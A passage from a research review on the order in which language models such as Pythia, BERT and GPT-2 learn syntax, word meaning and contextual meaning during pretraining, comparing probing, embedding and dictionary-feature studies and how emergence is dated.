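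The two views conflict if the staged view includes the claim that models build word classes from token features. Token features may come first without classes being built from them. If the model had to learn each verb's typical continuations and then generalize over them, differences between individual verbs should have appeared in its predictions before differences between classes, and they did not. Xu and colleagues found that some token features later widen into concepts, but that finding does not show whether the model was already making similar predictions for the related words.

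These results also conflict with a strict order of syntax before semantics, because GPT-2 distinguished recipients from destinations before it learned relative clauses. Some basic syntax could still come before most semantics. Transitivity emerged before the verb classes, and neither experiment tested subject-verb agreement, which supplies much of the crosscoder evidence on syntax.

Jian and Manning acknowledge that they studied only constructions involving verbs, in one architecture and one language. They did not test word parts, such as the "-ness" that turns adjectives into nouns, or examine how the model's activations changed. Bayazit and colleagues' features, by contrast, mainly concern nouns. The early influence of their "-ists" detector could mean that Pythia learned agreement for some groups of words before others, but the detector already covers many nouns, so it is not an example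 of learning one word at a time. Applying Jian and Manning's measures to agreement at the same Pythia checkpoints would show whether individual nouns, nouns that share an ending, or all plural nouns are the first to affect the choice of verb.

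## A rival view: syntactic and semantic information arrive together

The best evidence for the simultaneous view comes from single words. Models learn which words are similar in meaning at roughly the time they learn which belong to the same grammatical class. The evidence on meanings that depend on context is mixed. Pythia starts to separate the senses of an ambiguous noun about as early as it learns agreement, but it only learns much later what "let alone" implies.

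### Four probing tasks in ALBERT

The claim is older than the crosscoder studies. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights, for 1 million steps and ran linear probes on its activations during training. The probes covered two syntactic tasks (part of speech and phrase type) and two semantic tasks (coreference and semantic roles).

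In the model's eighth layer, scores on all four tasks rose together. The two syntactic scores climbed quickly for 100,000 steps and then levelled off. The score for semantic roles peaked near step 150,000 and then declined slightly. Chiang and colleagues concluded that "semantic knowledge and syntactic knowledge are developed simultaneously during pretraining". They found similar results in BERT and in ELECTRA, a model with a different training task.

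The syntactic and semantic role scores began to rise at the same time, but the semantic role scores took about 50% longer to peak. In Nikoulina and colleagues' RoBERTa run, semantic role scores also kept improving after syntactic scores had levelled off, so the two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. The tasks also overlap, because the noun before the verb in an active English sentence usually names the one who acts. A probe can therefore get many roles right from grammar alone, which would make its score rise along with the syntactic scores.

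### Distances between words in the embedding table

Papadimitriou and Prince tested for syntactic and semantic information without training classifiers. They examined the embedding tables of Pythia-12B at 153 checkpoints and OLMo-7B at 186, and asked whether words that people consider similar have similar embeddings.

People judge "car" and "truck" to be very similar. To test whether the model's embeddings match that judgment, Papadimitriou and Prince rank the entries of each word's vector by size and measure how much the two rankings differ. With random weights, the rankings are nearly unrelated. If training gives the two words similar vectors, the rankings differ less.

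They repeat this for the word pairs in SimLex, a collection of 999 pairs that 500 people rated for similarity, leaving out words that are not single tokens. They then compare the pairs two at a time. Suppose people rate "car" and "truck" as more similar than "car" and "road". If the embeddings of "car" and "truck" are also closer together, that counts as an agreement. Leaving ties aside, the final score is a correlation called Kendall's τ:

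τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (number of comparisons)

For syntax, the team replaced the human ratings with grammatical labels. Two words have a distance of 0 if they share a part of speech and 1 otherwise. Other versions used Wiktionary tags, such as "transitive", and VerbNet, which groups verbs that take the same arguments.

Pythia's correlation with SimLex, a measure of word similarity, came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. Its correlations with the three syntactic measures also peaked early, then settled at somewhat lower values. OLMo behaved much the same, except that its correlation with part of speech kept rising after a sharp increase at about the same point as Pythia's. If emergence means levelling off, part of speech emerged after word similarity in OLMo.

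The syntactic correlations were lower than the semantic ones, but this does not show that embeddings contain less syntax. The part-of-speech measure puts "car" at distance 0 from "truck", "road" and every other noun, so embeddings that also separate nouns by meaning cannot match it closely. Papadimitriou and Prince therefore advise against treating the size of a correlation as a measure of how strongly embeddings encode a property.

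"Early" also covers a long period here. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia has learned most of basic agreement by step 2,000, a fifth of the way to step 10,000. Syntax and semantics could emerge in a definite order during the first few thousand steps and still both level off early by this standard.

The embeddings kept moving substantially after step 20,000, although their correlations with the linguistic measures had settled. The largest late changes brought rare technical nouns closer to their plurals, as with "neutrino" and "neutrinos". This movement helps explain why Shirin Abkenar and colleagues, who compare each embedding with its final state, date the emergence of semantic features in Pythia so much later.

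### What co-occurrence can explain

Similar embeddings may reflect which words occur together rather than abstract semantic features. Papadimitriou and Prince's comparison with GloVe, an older method that builds word vectors from counts of nearby words, partly supports this. They used two sets of human ratings, one for similar words such as "car" and "truck" and one for related but dissimilar words such as "car" and "road".

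| Vectors | Correlation with similarity | Correlation with relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, final checkpoint | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| GloVe | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Counting nearby words is evidently enough to match Pythia on similarity. But if Pythia's embeddings only placed neighboring words close together, they would match the relatedness ratings better. The embeddings of "car" and "truck" are probably similar because the two words occur in the same kinds of context, such as after "drove the", and treating them alike helps a model predict text. This would also group nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. Word classes and word similarity may appear together in the embedding table because both come from the same statistics.

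Frequency is harder to rule out. The embeddings of common words settled sooner than those of rare words, and the embeddings of grammatical words such as "the" settled sooner than those of content words such as "cat". Because grammatical words are also among the most common, Papadimitriou and Prince could not separate the effect of frequency from that of word type. ALBERT similarly learned to reconstruct determiners and prepositions from its activations before it could reconstruct nouns.

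The embedding table also can't contain everything that the staged view calls syntactic or semantic. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so it can encode that "teachers" is a plural noun, but not that it is the subject of a particular verb. It also can't represent an abstract theme running through a passage. For example, the middle-layer feature that Inaba and colleagues found for passages defining a term depends on a combination of many words. The embedding results therefore support the simultaneous view only for word classes and word similarity.

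### Grammatical properties in Pythia and Apertus

Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, examined activations, which do depend on context. For each short excerpt of text, they took the activation vector of the last token and found its 1,000 nearest neighbors among the vectors of 15,000 other excerpts. They estimated the dimension of this cloud of neighbors, meaning the number of independent directions in which it spreads. A line has a dimension of 1 and a flat sheet has a dimension of 2. In the middle layer of the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, the average dimension was about 108.

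The team then tried to predict each excerpt's estimate from 46 properties of its text, including its length, its share of nouns and how often a verb has a subject. The R² in the table is the share of the variation between excerpts that these properties predict in Pythia's middle layer.

| Step | Tokens | R² | Most useful properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.197 | Word length, punctuation, determiners |
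| 8,000 | 16.8 billion | 0.479 | Number of sentences, proper nouns, word length |
| 21,000 | 44 billion | 0.522 | Word length, pronouns, proper nouns |
| 55,000 | 115 billion | 0.523 | Common nouns, word length, pronouns |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.505 | Common nouns, word length, pronouns |

Most of the improvement came between steps 512 and 8,000. But at step 8,000 the number of sentences was far more useful than any other property, so a large part of that improvement reflects the form of the text rather than its grammar. Word classes became more important by step 21,000.

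The team repeated the analysis on Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The middle-layer R² was already 0.446 at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and was 0.439 at the end of training. The share of common nouns was the most useful property in that layer at all seven checkpoints.

Domenichelli and colleagues warn that the two series of checkpoints can't be aligned. Apertus's first checkpoint comes 1.4 percent of the way through its training, but by then the model has processed 70 percent as many tokens as Pythia does in its whole run. The results are consistent with grammatical organization that forms early and lasts. They don't show whether the models learn meaning at the same time, because none of the 46 properties measures meaning directly.

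### Word meaning and contextual meaning

Findings that semantics emerges early and findings that it emerges late can both be correct if they concern different kinds of meaning. **Word meaning** is what a word means by itself, including how close that is to the meanings of other words. **Contextual meaning** depends on how words combine, as when "marinated" shows that "lamb" refers to meat.

Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, compared syntactic and semantic learning in Pythia-12B at 19 checkpoints. They tested grammar with BLiMP and word meaning with COMPS, a benchmark on the properties of different kinds of things. They also wrote a new test of contextual meaning, which covers the phrases "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind".

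One of their sentences is "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". It implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift, so the model should prefer a follow-up sentence with "easier" to one with "harder". General knowledge about rocks favors "easier" too. To separate the two influences, the team replaced "let alone" with "or" and measured the preference again:

preference = log p("easier" sentence) − log p("harder" sentence)

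The model passes if its preference is stronger after "let alone" than after "or". For instance, if the value is 3 after "let alone" and 2 after "or", then "let alone" has had an effect beyond that of the model's existing information about rocks.

Accuracy on both BLiMP and COMPS levelled off well before accuracy on this test rose above chance. So grammar and word meaning both emerged early, as the simultaneous view predicts, but this kind of contextual meaning emerged late, as the staged view predicts.

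The rarity of these expressions does not alone explain why the model learned their meaning late, since it learned their grammar much earlier, including that "let alone" sounds wrong in "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". Scivetti and colleagues caution that they tested form and meaning in different ways, so the form tests may just be easier. Part of the delay may also come from the time the model needs to learn about the world. Its gains on "let alone" and the similar expressions were moderately correlated (0.48) with its gains on a test of physical relations.

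A study of whole sentences found a similar gap. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured how much of a sentence's activation vector comes from its structure and how much from its meaning. For structure, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. "We must carefully observe the rules" has the same sequence as "We can barely see the stars", for example. Their meanings differ, so averaging many such sentences mostly leaves what their structure has in common. For meaning, they averaged the sentence's translations into six languages. If x is the sentence's vector and s is one of these averages, then

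share = (x · s)² / (|x|² |s|²)

A share of 1 means the two vectors lie along the same line, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In Pythia-6.9B, the share for structure rose sharply by step 512 and peaked at roughly half very early in training. The share for meaning grew gradually in the middle layers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Pythia's training text is mostly English. An average of Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish sentences can capture an English sentence's meaning only if the model represents those languages in a similar way. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that the training data contains enough text in other languages for the method to work. Even so, the gradual rise might reflect when Pythia connected the languages rather than when it learned what English sentences mean. The structure measure is also limited, because a vector can encode a sequence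 of word classes without representing which noun is the subject of which verb.

Some contextual meaning appears early. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested Pythia models on 504 pairs of sentences with ambiguous nouns, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". At each checkpoint, they measured the distance between the two activation vectors for "lamb". People had rated how related the two uses are, and Rivière and Trott calculated how much of the variation in these ratings the distances explained.

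The results improved markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.1 billion and 4.2 billion tokens). The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, was close to its final score by step 2,000. Bayazit and colleagues saw the 1-billion-parameter Pythia learn agreement during the same period. The checkpoints therefore show no clear gap in time between learning syntax and learning this kind of meaning.

The test is easy, however, because the word that determines the noun's meaning comes immediately before it. Rivière and Trott also tried separating the two words with a phrase such as "kind of". They focused on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads that linked the noun to the earlier word were sensitive to that word's position. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads were less affected by such changes. Larger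 models also kept improving on the original test well after step 2,000, so even for ambiguous nouns, models learn only part of the contextual meaning at the same time as agreement.

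## Whether the order depends on how emergence is measured

Pythia's larger models begin to separate the senses of words like "lamb" by step 2,000 but keep improving long afterwards, so the ability emerges early if dated by when improvement starts and late if dated by when it levels off. Much of the evidence on order has the same ambiguity. Researchers date emergence by at least five kinds of rule, which can put syntax first, put semantics first or produce a tie on the same data. Feature dictionaries, labels and checkpoint spacing add further biases. Most of these problems don't undermine the finding that broader features follow token features, but the finding that semantics follows syntax is less robust.

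### Five rules applied to one pair of curves

Suppose a researcher tests a model at every step of training with two sets of two-choice questions, one on syntax and one on semantics. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and both curves rise from there:

accuracy at step s = 0.50 + gain / (1 + e^(−4(log₁₀ s − 3)))

The gain is 0.45 for syntax and 0.25 for semantics, so the curves end at 0.95 and 0.75. Both reach their halfway point at step 1,000. At any step, the model has made the same share of its eventual progress on each test.

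| Rule | Version used here | Syntax emerges at step | Semantics emerges at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detectable change | 0.05 above the starting accuracy | 300 | 450 |
| Fixed threshold | Accuracy of 0.70 | 880 | 2,220 |
| Share of the final level | 90% of the curve's own gain | 3,540 | 3,540 |
| Share of the final level | 90% of the final accuracy | 2,140 | 1,630 |
| Peak strength | Highest accuracy | Last checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
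| Levelling off | Within 0.02 of the final accuracy | 5,850 | 4,080 |

Syntax appears to come first at a fixed threshold of 0.70 accuracy because reaching it requires a gain of 0.20 over chance, which is 44 percent of the syntactic curve's total rise but 80 percent of the semantic curve's. The two tie when each curve is measured against its own total gain. Semantics comes first when each is measured against its final accuracy, because that includes the 0.50 that comes from guessing, which is a larger share of the final score for a curve that ends lower.

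A fixed threshold shows when a model reaches a given standard on a task, which may be what matters to someone using the model. But it is a poor guide to the order of learning if one test is easier than the other. The tests often do differ in difficulty, because models do better on agreement than on several phenomena that mix syntax and meaning. A threshold set as a share of each test's total gain corrects for this, but it treats a trivial rise from 0.50 to 0.52 the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.95.

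If one curve finishes rising before the other starts, all of these rules except the peak give the same order. In the example, each curve goes from 10 to 90 percent of its gain between about step 280 and step 3,540. For two curves of this shape not to overlap, the step number of the later midpoint would have to be more than 12 times that of the earlier one.

### The rules behind the published orders

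He et al. use a strict version of the first-change rule. They call a category of words, such as nouns for animals, decodable from Pythia's readout once a probe's accuracy stays at least 0.05 above its starting value, and at or above 0.55, for three checkpoints in a row. Requiring three checkpoints guards against a single lucky score. By this rule, all 35 of their categories are decodable in Pythia-160M by step 1,000. For 33 of them, accuracy also exceeds the 95th percentile of two controls by step 512. One control uses shuffled labels and the other uses matched random data. Jian and Manning likewise compare the steps at which differences between verbs first become evident.

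Shirin Abkenar and colleagues look for a "first turning point", where the probability of the correct word form starts to rise. In Pythia, the probabilities level off only after 10 to 100 times as many tokens, so using the levelling-off point instead can place the emergence of the same ability much later in training.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses a fixed threshold of 0.70, as in the example. Liu and colleagues, who probed RoBERTa, set the threshold at 97 percent of each task's best score. Zhang and colleagues set it at 90 percent of the improvement when estimating how much text a model needs. Chiang and colleagues, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, and Papadimitriou and Prince mainly compared when scores levelled off.

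The dictionary studies use their own measures of emergence. Xu and colleagues count a feature as formed once it has a meaning that it keeps until the end of training, which applies a levelling-off rule to labels. Bayazit and colleagues assign a feature to the checkpoint where most of its effect on verb choice occurs. When they compare two checkpoints, they assign a feature to the later one if that checkpoint's share of the effect is above 0.7, and to the earlier one if that share is below 0.3. Inaba and colleagues compare the mix of feature types at six checkpoints in their hand-labelled analysis, but do not date individual features.

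Ge and colleagues correlate a feature's complexity with when its decoder norm peaks. Most of their features start to form around the same step, so dating features by their first change would show much less of an order. The peak is also sensitive to small increases late in training. If a feature reached 95 percent of its full strength by step 2,000 and then kept rising slowly, it would peak at the end of training, and Ge and colleagues would date it alongside features that had only just formed. Dating by first change would be hard with their norms, though, because their crosscoder leaves small positive norms even for features that are absent.

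Some structure also fades during training, so its peak and its final level give different pictures of when it emerged. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trains models on small artificial languages and tests whether inputs with similar meanings have similar representations. The match between meaning and representation is close early in training and then weakens. A researcher who dated this structure by its peak would call it early, but one who examined only the final model might find little of it.

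The comparison by Scivetti and colleagues is unusually secure for this reason. In Pythia-12B, scores on grammar levelled off before scores on the meaning of "let alone" and similar phrases rose above chance, so syntax came first even if we date syntax late and semantics early. The order of Ge and colleagues' previous-token and induction features is also secure, because the previous-token features had formed before most induction features appeared. Jian and Manning's verb classes and individual verbs were only one checkpoint apart, so their order is far less secure.

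### What a dictionary finds when there is little to find

Heap and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders find token features even in random networks, so a clear label on an early feature is weak evidence that training produced the feature. They scored each label by marking tokens in passages and asking a language model whether the marks fell where the feature was active. The scores for trained and randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped.

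Heap and colleagues found that only the trained networks had more varied features in deeper layers, so they do not conclude that autoencoders miss what training adds. They also cite two studies in which autoencoders did much better on trained networks, one with a single-layer language model and one with models that play chess. Ge and colleagues excluded features that exist from the start when they tested complexity. The problem therefore mostly affects the claim that models *learn* token features first, and has little effect on the claim that broader features come later.

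Even the starting point is uncertain. At step 100, Inaba and colleagues found features that were active on seemingly random fragments of text, whereas Heap and colleagues found features for one or a few tokens in random networks. Layer depth may explain the difference, since Inaba and colleagues studied a layer halfway through their model, and Ge and colleagues found that features from initialization make up the majority only in the lowest layers of Pythia-160M. Timing may also explain it, since these features weaken sharply around step 128 in Pythia.

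Dictionaries may also favor common features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Each of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

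If real dictionaries behave this way, a detector for a common word piece will, at every checkpoint, be easier to find than one for a rare concept. A constant bias would not by itself change the mix of features over training, but it could hide a rare semantic feature until it became strong, making it seem to emerge later than it did.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some of their parts frozen at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when their features were used to edit the model's behavior. The frozen autoencoders were not random dictionaries, because their remaining parts could still learn. Even so, good scores on standard tests can't establish that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Ge and colleagues provide better evidence by removing features, at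 least for the features they link to agreement.

A crosscoder can also split one feature into several over time. Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long passages of repeated text and replace one another over the course of training. When they increased the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the number of versions grew, although each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one. Dating only the last version would make the model appear to learn to detect repetition much later than it did. Ge and colleagues report that such splitting is rare and mainly affects features that are active on a lot of text.

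### Who labels the features, and how many

Bayazit and colleagues warn that people find features from early checkpoints harder to interpret. In their crosscoder for Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, 8 of the 18 features they list have no label. The labeled early features could be mostly token features because a person can easily spot a repeated word but may not recognize a half-formed grammatical class. But in the same team's comparison of 4 billion tokens with the end of training, nearly half of the listed features also lack labels, so the missing labels are not all at the start.

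Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing each feature's examples at the final checkpoint, when its meaning is clearest, and following them back through earlier checkpoints. As a result, they can't use their progress measure on features that existed only in the middle of training.

The samples are small. Inaba and colleagues labelled 100 features per checkpoint, so if 30 are token features, the true share could plausibly be from 21 to 39 percent. They took the first 100 in each dictionary, which should be as good as a random sample because the numbering has no meaning. Ge and colleagues' correlation between complexity and peak time also comes from 100 features. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48, so the relationship is probably real but could be very weak.

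Labelling features also requires judgment. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate each feature from only ten examples. If all ten examples for a plural-noun feature happened to contain "people", Claude could easily rate it as a single-word detector. Inaba and colleagues labelled features by hand and acknowledge that this is subjective.

Bayazit and colleagues reduced the risk by labelling features without seeing when they emerged. Ge and colleagues used fixed rules, which need no judge, to identify previous-token and induction features, and these features show a much clearer order than the complexity ratings do.

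### Choosing features by a grammatical task

Bayazit and colleagues chose features by their effect on agreement, so those features will tend to be grammatical, whatever else the model has learned. The few semantic features selected may reflect the test sentences. For example, the team suspects that BLOOM's feature for "boss" in several languages appears in the results because that noun is common in the test data. The point in training at which this feature emerged may indicate when the model could use "boss" for agreement, but it is little help in dating semantic features in general.

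The filter was the same at every checkpoint and did not exclude word-piece detectors, so a fixed preference for grammar can't explain why detectors for endings such as "-ists" have more influence early and detectors for noun classes have more influence later. But the filter is less reliable at 128 million tokens, when Pythia-1B chooses the right verb only slightly more often than it would by chance. At that point a feature can rank among the most influential without helping the model much.

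The dates also depend on which checkpoints share a crosscoder. In the crosscoder for 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, a detector for words beginning with "man" has 90 percent of its effect at the earlier checkpoint, so it appears to be disappearing. In the crosscoder that also includes the end of training, a similar detector has almost no effect at 4 billion tokens but nearly half of its total effect at the end. A feature that seems to have disappeared may therefore only be inactive at the last checkpoint included.

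### One layer and three checkpoints

Most of the dictionary results come from one layer near the middle of each model. Bayazit and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found abstract linguistic information there, between the layers that process input and those that handle prediction. But a feature can form in another layer before it appears in the middle one, and a study of only the middle layer would then date its emergence too late.

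Layers differ at the same checkpoint. At step 8,000 of Pythia-6.9B, Domenichelli and colleagues could use text properties to predict 48 percent of the variation in their measure of local dimension in layer 16, but only 40 percent in layer 31. The best evidence that a pattern holds across layers comes from Ge and colleagues, who trained smaller crosscoders on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M and found the same pattern as in layer 6 in most of the middle layers. However, they did not run their tests of complexity and agreement on layers other than 6.

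The spacing of checkpoints is a harder limit, because Pythia's public series has only steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 across the period when many features form. Features that emerge at steps 1,050 and 1,950 will both be dated to step 2,000, while features that emerge at steps 990 and 1,010 will be dated 1,000 steps apart. In the invented example, the first detectable changes at steps 300 and 450 would both appear at step 512, so their order would be lost. Dates from this part of training are therefore uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

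The broad pattern holds with fewer checkpoints. When Ge and colleagues dropped every other checkpoint from their set of 32, the overall evolution of features looked nearly identical, only coarser. Domenichelli and colleagues used even fewer checkpoints, so they can place the largest change in Pythia's local dimension only between steps 512 and 8,000.

More checkpoints help only if some are early. Xu and colleagues count about 1,454 public checkpoints for the first OLMo models, far more than Pythia's 154 per model. Ge and colleagues still could not use OLMo to study the start of feature learning, because its checkpoints begin too late in training. Xu and colleagues also report that the developers of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 released no intermediate checkpoints.

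### No dictionary study sorts features into all three levels

None of the four main dictionary studies sorts features into the three levels of the staged view. Neither Inaba and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues have a syntactic category, so Xu and colleagues count a feature for "arrive" and "arrives" as a weak concept, although the two words are partly related by grammar. Bayazit and colleagues describe each feature freely, which allows any kind of label, but they select the features by syntax beforehand. Ge and colleagues' complexity scale would not distinguish a feature for past-tense verbs from one for words meaning "happy".

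The three-stage order therefore combines separate results. Dictionary studies show features changing from tokens to concepts and from word pieces to grammatical classes, while most of the evidence that syntax emerges before meaning comes from probes and sentence tests. Combining these results assumes that "concept" in one study and "semantic" in another refer to the same kind of thing, and that emergence dates based on decoder norms are comparable with those based on accuracy.

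No published study of a text model appears to have tested the whole order with one dictionary. To do this, researchers would draw features at random from a crosscoder and have people who do not know when the features emerged sort them into token, syntactic, semantic, mixed and unclear groups. They would then report several kinds of emergence date for each group.

The closest existing work is on speech. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch and followed nine levels of structure, including speech sounds, syllables, word forms, word meanings and parts of speech. They used neither dictionaries nor ordinary classification probes. They argue that measures of how representations cluster, or of the distances between them, are more sensitive to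 small changes between checkpoints.

Their test of meaning also controls for part of speech. They compared the distances between words in the speech model with the distances in a text-based model of word meaning, but only among words with the same part of speech. Separating nouns from verbs can by itself raise a model's score on many tests of word similarity, but not on this one.

The nine levels had distinct learning curves, which the training task strongly affected. The curves were more parallel when the models learned to predict labels derived from an earlier model's internal representations. These results may not apply to text models, because a speech model has to find the words in continuous sound, while a text model receives input already split into tokens.

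## Whether syntax arrives with a sudden drop in the loss

BERT's loss drops steeply when the model starts to learn syntax, and an experiment that interfered with training suggests that the two are connected. Decoder models also learn basic grammatical agreement early, but this takes a longer part of training than BERT's drop does. The best-known sudden change in their loss comes from learning to copy repeated text, which requires no grammar.

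### Attention heads that follow grammatical links

The claim comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which trained BERT from scratch with three seeds. Each attention head weights the words it draws information from, and in trained BERT models, some heads each specialize in one grammatical relation. When the model predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may put most of its weight on the adjective "ugly" and another on the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

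The attachment score measures how well attention weights work as a crude parser. To predict a word's parent, meaning the word it depends on, an attention head picks the word that shares the largest attention weight with it, in either direction. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct, using the best head for each grammatical relation.

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, or about 2.6 billion to 3.9 billion tokens. The attachment score jumped at the start of the drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs then rose sharply as the loss kept falling. Most of the BLiMP tests improved at that point, although a few had got worse earlier, when the attention pattern formed.

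To date these changes, the team looked for the step t at which a curve f bends upward most sharply:

bend(t) = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Even a smooth curve has a sharpest bend, so using this rule to date a change doesn't show that the change was sudden. The evidence for that is the overall shape of the curves.

### Changing the attention pattern during training

The order of events could be a coincidence. Across 25 public BERT models with different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attachment score and either BLiMP accuracy or the loss. They therefore intervened in training by adding a term to the loss:

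training loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

The attention term takes the largest weight any head gives each linked pair and sums these weights. A positive λ penalizes the pattern and a negative λ rewards it.

| Model | Prediction loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP accuracy, step 100,000 | Prediction loss, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 |
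| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, neither the attachment score nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump. Suppressing the pattern for various lengths of time and then stopping changed when it formed, but the rise in BLiMP accuracy still came after it each time. These results are better evidence of a causal link than the order of events in ordinary training.

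The experiment does not show that grammar always depends on these heads. The suppressed models still scored well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and promoting the pattern did not improve BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000. Because grammatically linked words are often close together, the intervention also reduced attention to nearby words in general, which may explain some of the suppressed models' difficulty with grammar. A useful control would penalize attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked.

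The models trained with syntactic attention suppressed also had a sudden drop in the loss, at around step 6,000, so a steep drop can occur in BERT without it. Chen and colleagues link this drop to better use of distant context, and suggest that this strategy competes with syntactic attention. Suppressing syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps made it form faster afterwards, but much longer suppression prevented it from forming suddenly. The models performed worst when the team stopped the suppression during this drop in the loss.

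### Agreement in decoder models

Decoder models also learn agreement early. In Bayazit and colleagues' tests, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near 50 percent to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, in more than one step. A smaller change at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned some cases, such as irregular plural subjects, before harder ones with a distracting clause. OLMo-1B's progress was more staggered. It improved at 2 billion and 4 billion tokens and plateaued from about 33 billion.

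There is little reason to expect these changes in accuracy to come with a visible drop in the loss. Suppose one token in 50 is a verb that has to agree with its subject, and learning agreement doubles the probability of the right form. The loss on those verbs falls by 0.69 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.014. By the same reasoning, BERT's steep drop probably reflects much more than the grammar BLiMP tests. Attention to linked words can help a model predict many kinds of word, including "nests" in the earlier example.

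Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for BERT's attention pattern in Pythia and in small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves. Sudden rises in the attachment score came before improvements on BLiMP, as in BERT. The rises occurred at around 2 billion tokens in Pythia and 64 million in the GPT-2 models. Changing the batch size changed when they occurred, so the timing depends on the number of weight updates as well as the amount of text.

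The sequence that Chen and colleagues found evidently extends beyond masked models, but the syntax heads may matter less than their timing suggests. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the effects of intervening on heads that link verbs to their subjects and on random heads. Intervening on the specialized heads affected syntactic predictions significantly more on only one of the paper's two measures. Models seem to have other ways of passing on the same information.

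Ge and colleagues found that some features emerge abruptly and others gradually. The clearest sudden change was in the features' directions. After step 1,000, most features pointed in a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one, and they rotated slowly for the rest of training. In the agreement task, three features for phrases such as "near the desk" were each the most influential at different points in training. A model's accuracy could therefore stay steady while the features that support it change.

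### The loss bump from induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found a bump in the loss curve of decoder models early in training, where the loss fell more steeply for a short period between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens. The bump appeared in models of many sizes, provided they had more than one layer. In the same period, the models formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

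The team looked at how predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book changed during the bump. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" each time before.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the token before it. One-layer models can't combine two heads in this way, and they had no bump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models also became much better at using context.

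To measure that ability, the team compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 nats before the bump to about 0.4 nats after it. In small models, most of this difference disappeared when they removed the induction heads. For large models, the evidence is only that the heads formed around the same time as the difference grew, based on as few as 15 checkpoints.

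Induction applies the same rule to any two tokens, so it is not a grammatical ability. Researchers identify induction heads by giving the model the same random sequence of tokens twice. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same kind of sudden drop in loss in an artificial task that has no syntax, in which a network copies labels. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in its input. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss fell almost to zero.

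Induction and basic agreement are easy to confuse because models learn them in overlapping periods. Aoyama and Wilcox measured induction heads and syntactic heads in the same models, and found that better use of context followed the former and better grammar the latter. Researchers could measure how much each contributes to the loss by tracking the loss separately on repeated tokens and on words that depend on a grammatical link. Induction continues to develop after the bump, since most of the induction features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder appear only after step 10,000.

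### Sudden onsets and parallel learning in GPT-2

Two studies of GPT-2 disagree on whether models learn grammatical abilities one after another. Jian and Manning found that the model starts learning transitivity, verb classes and relative clauses at distinct points in training. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, also found a consistent order, but concluded that the abilities develop in parallel at different speeds.

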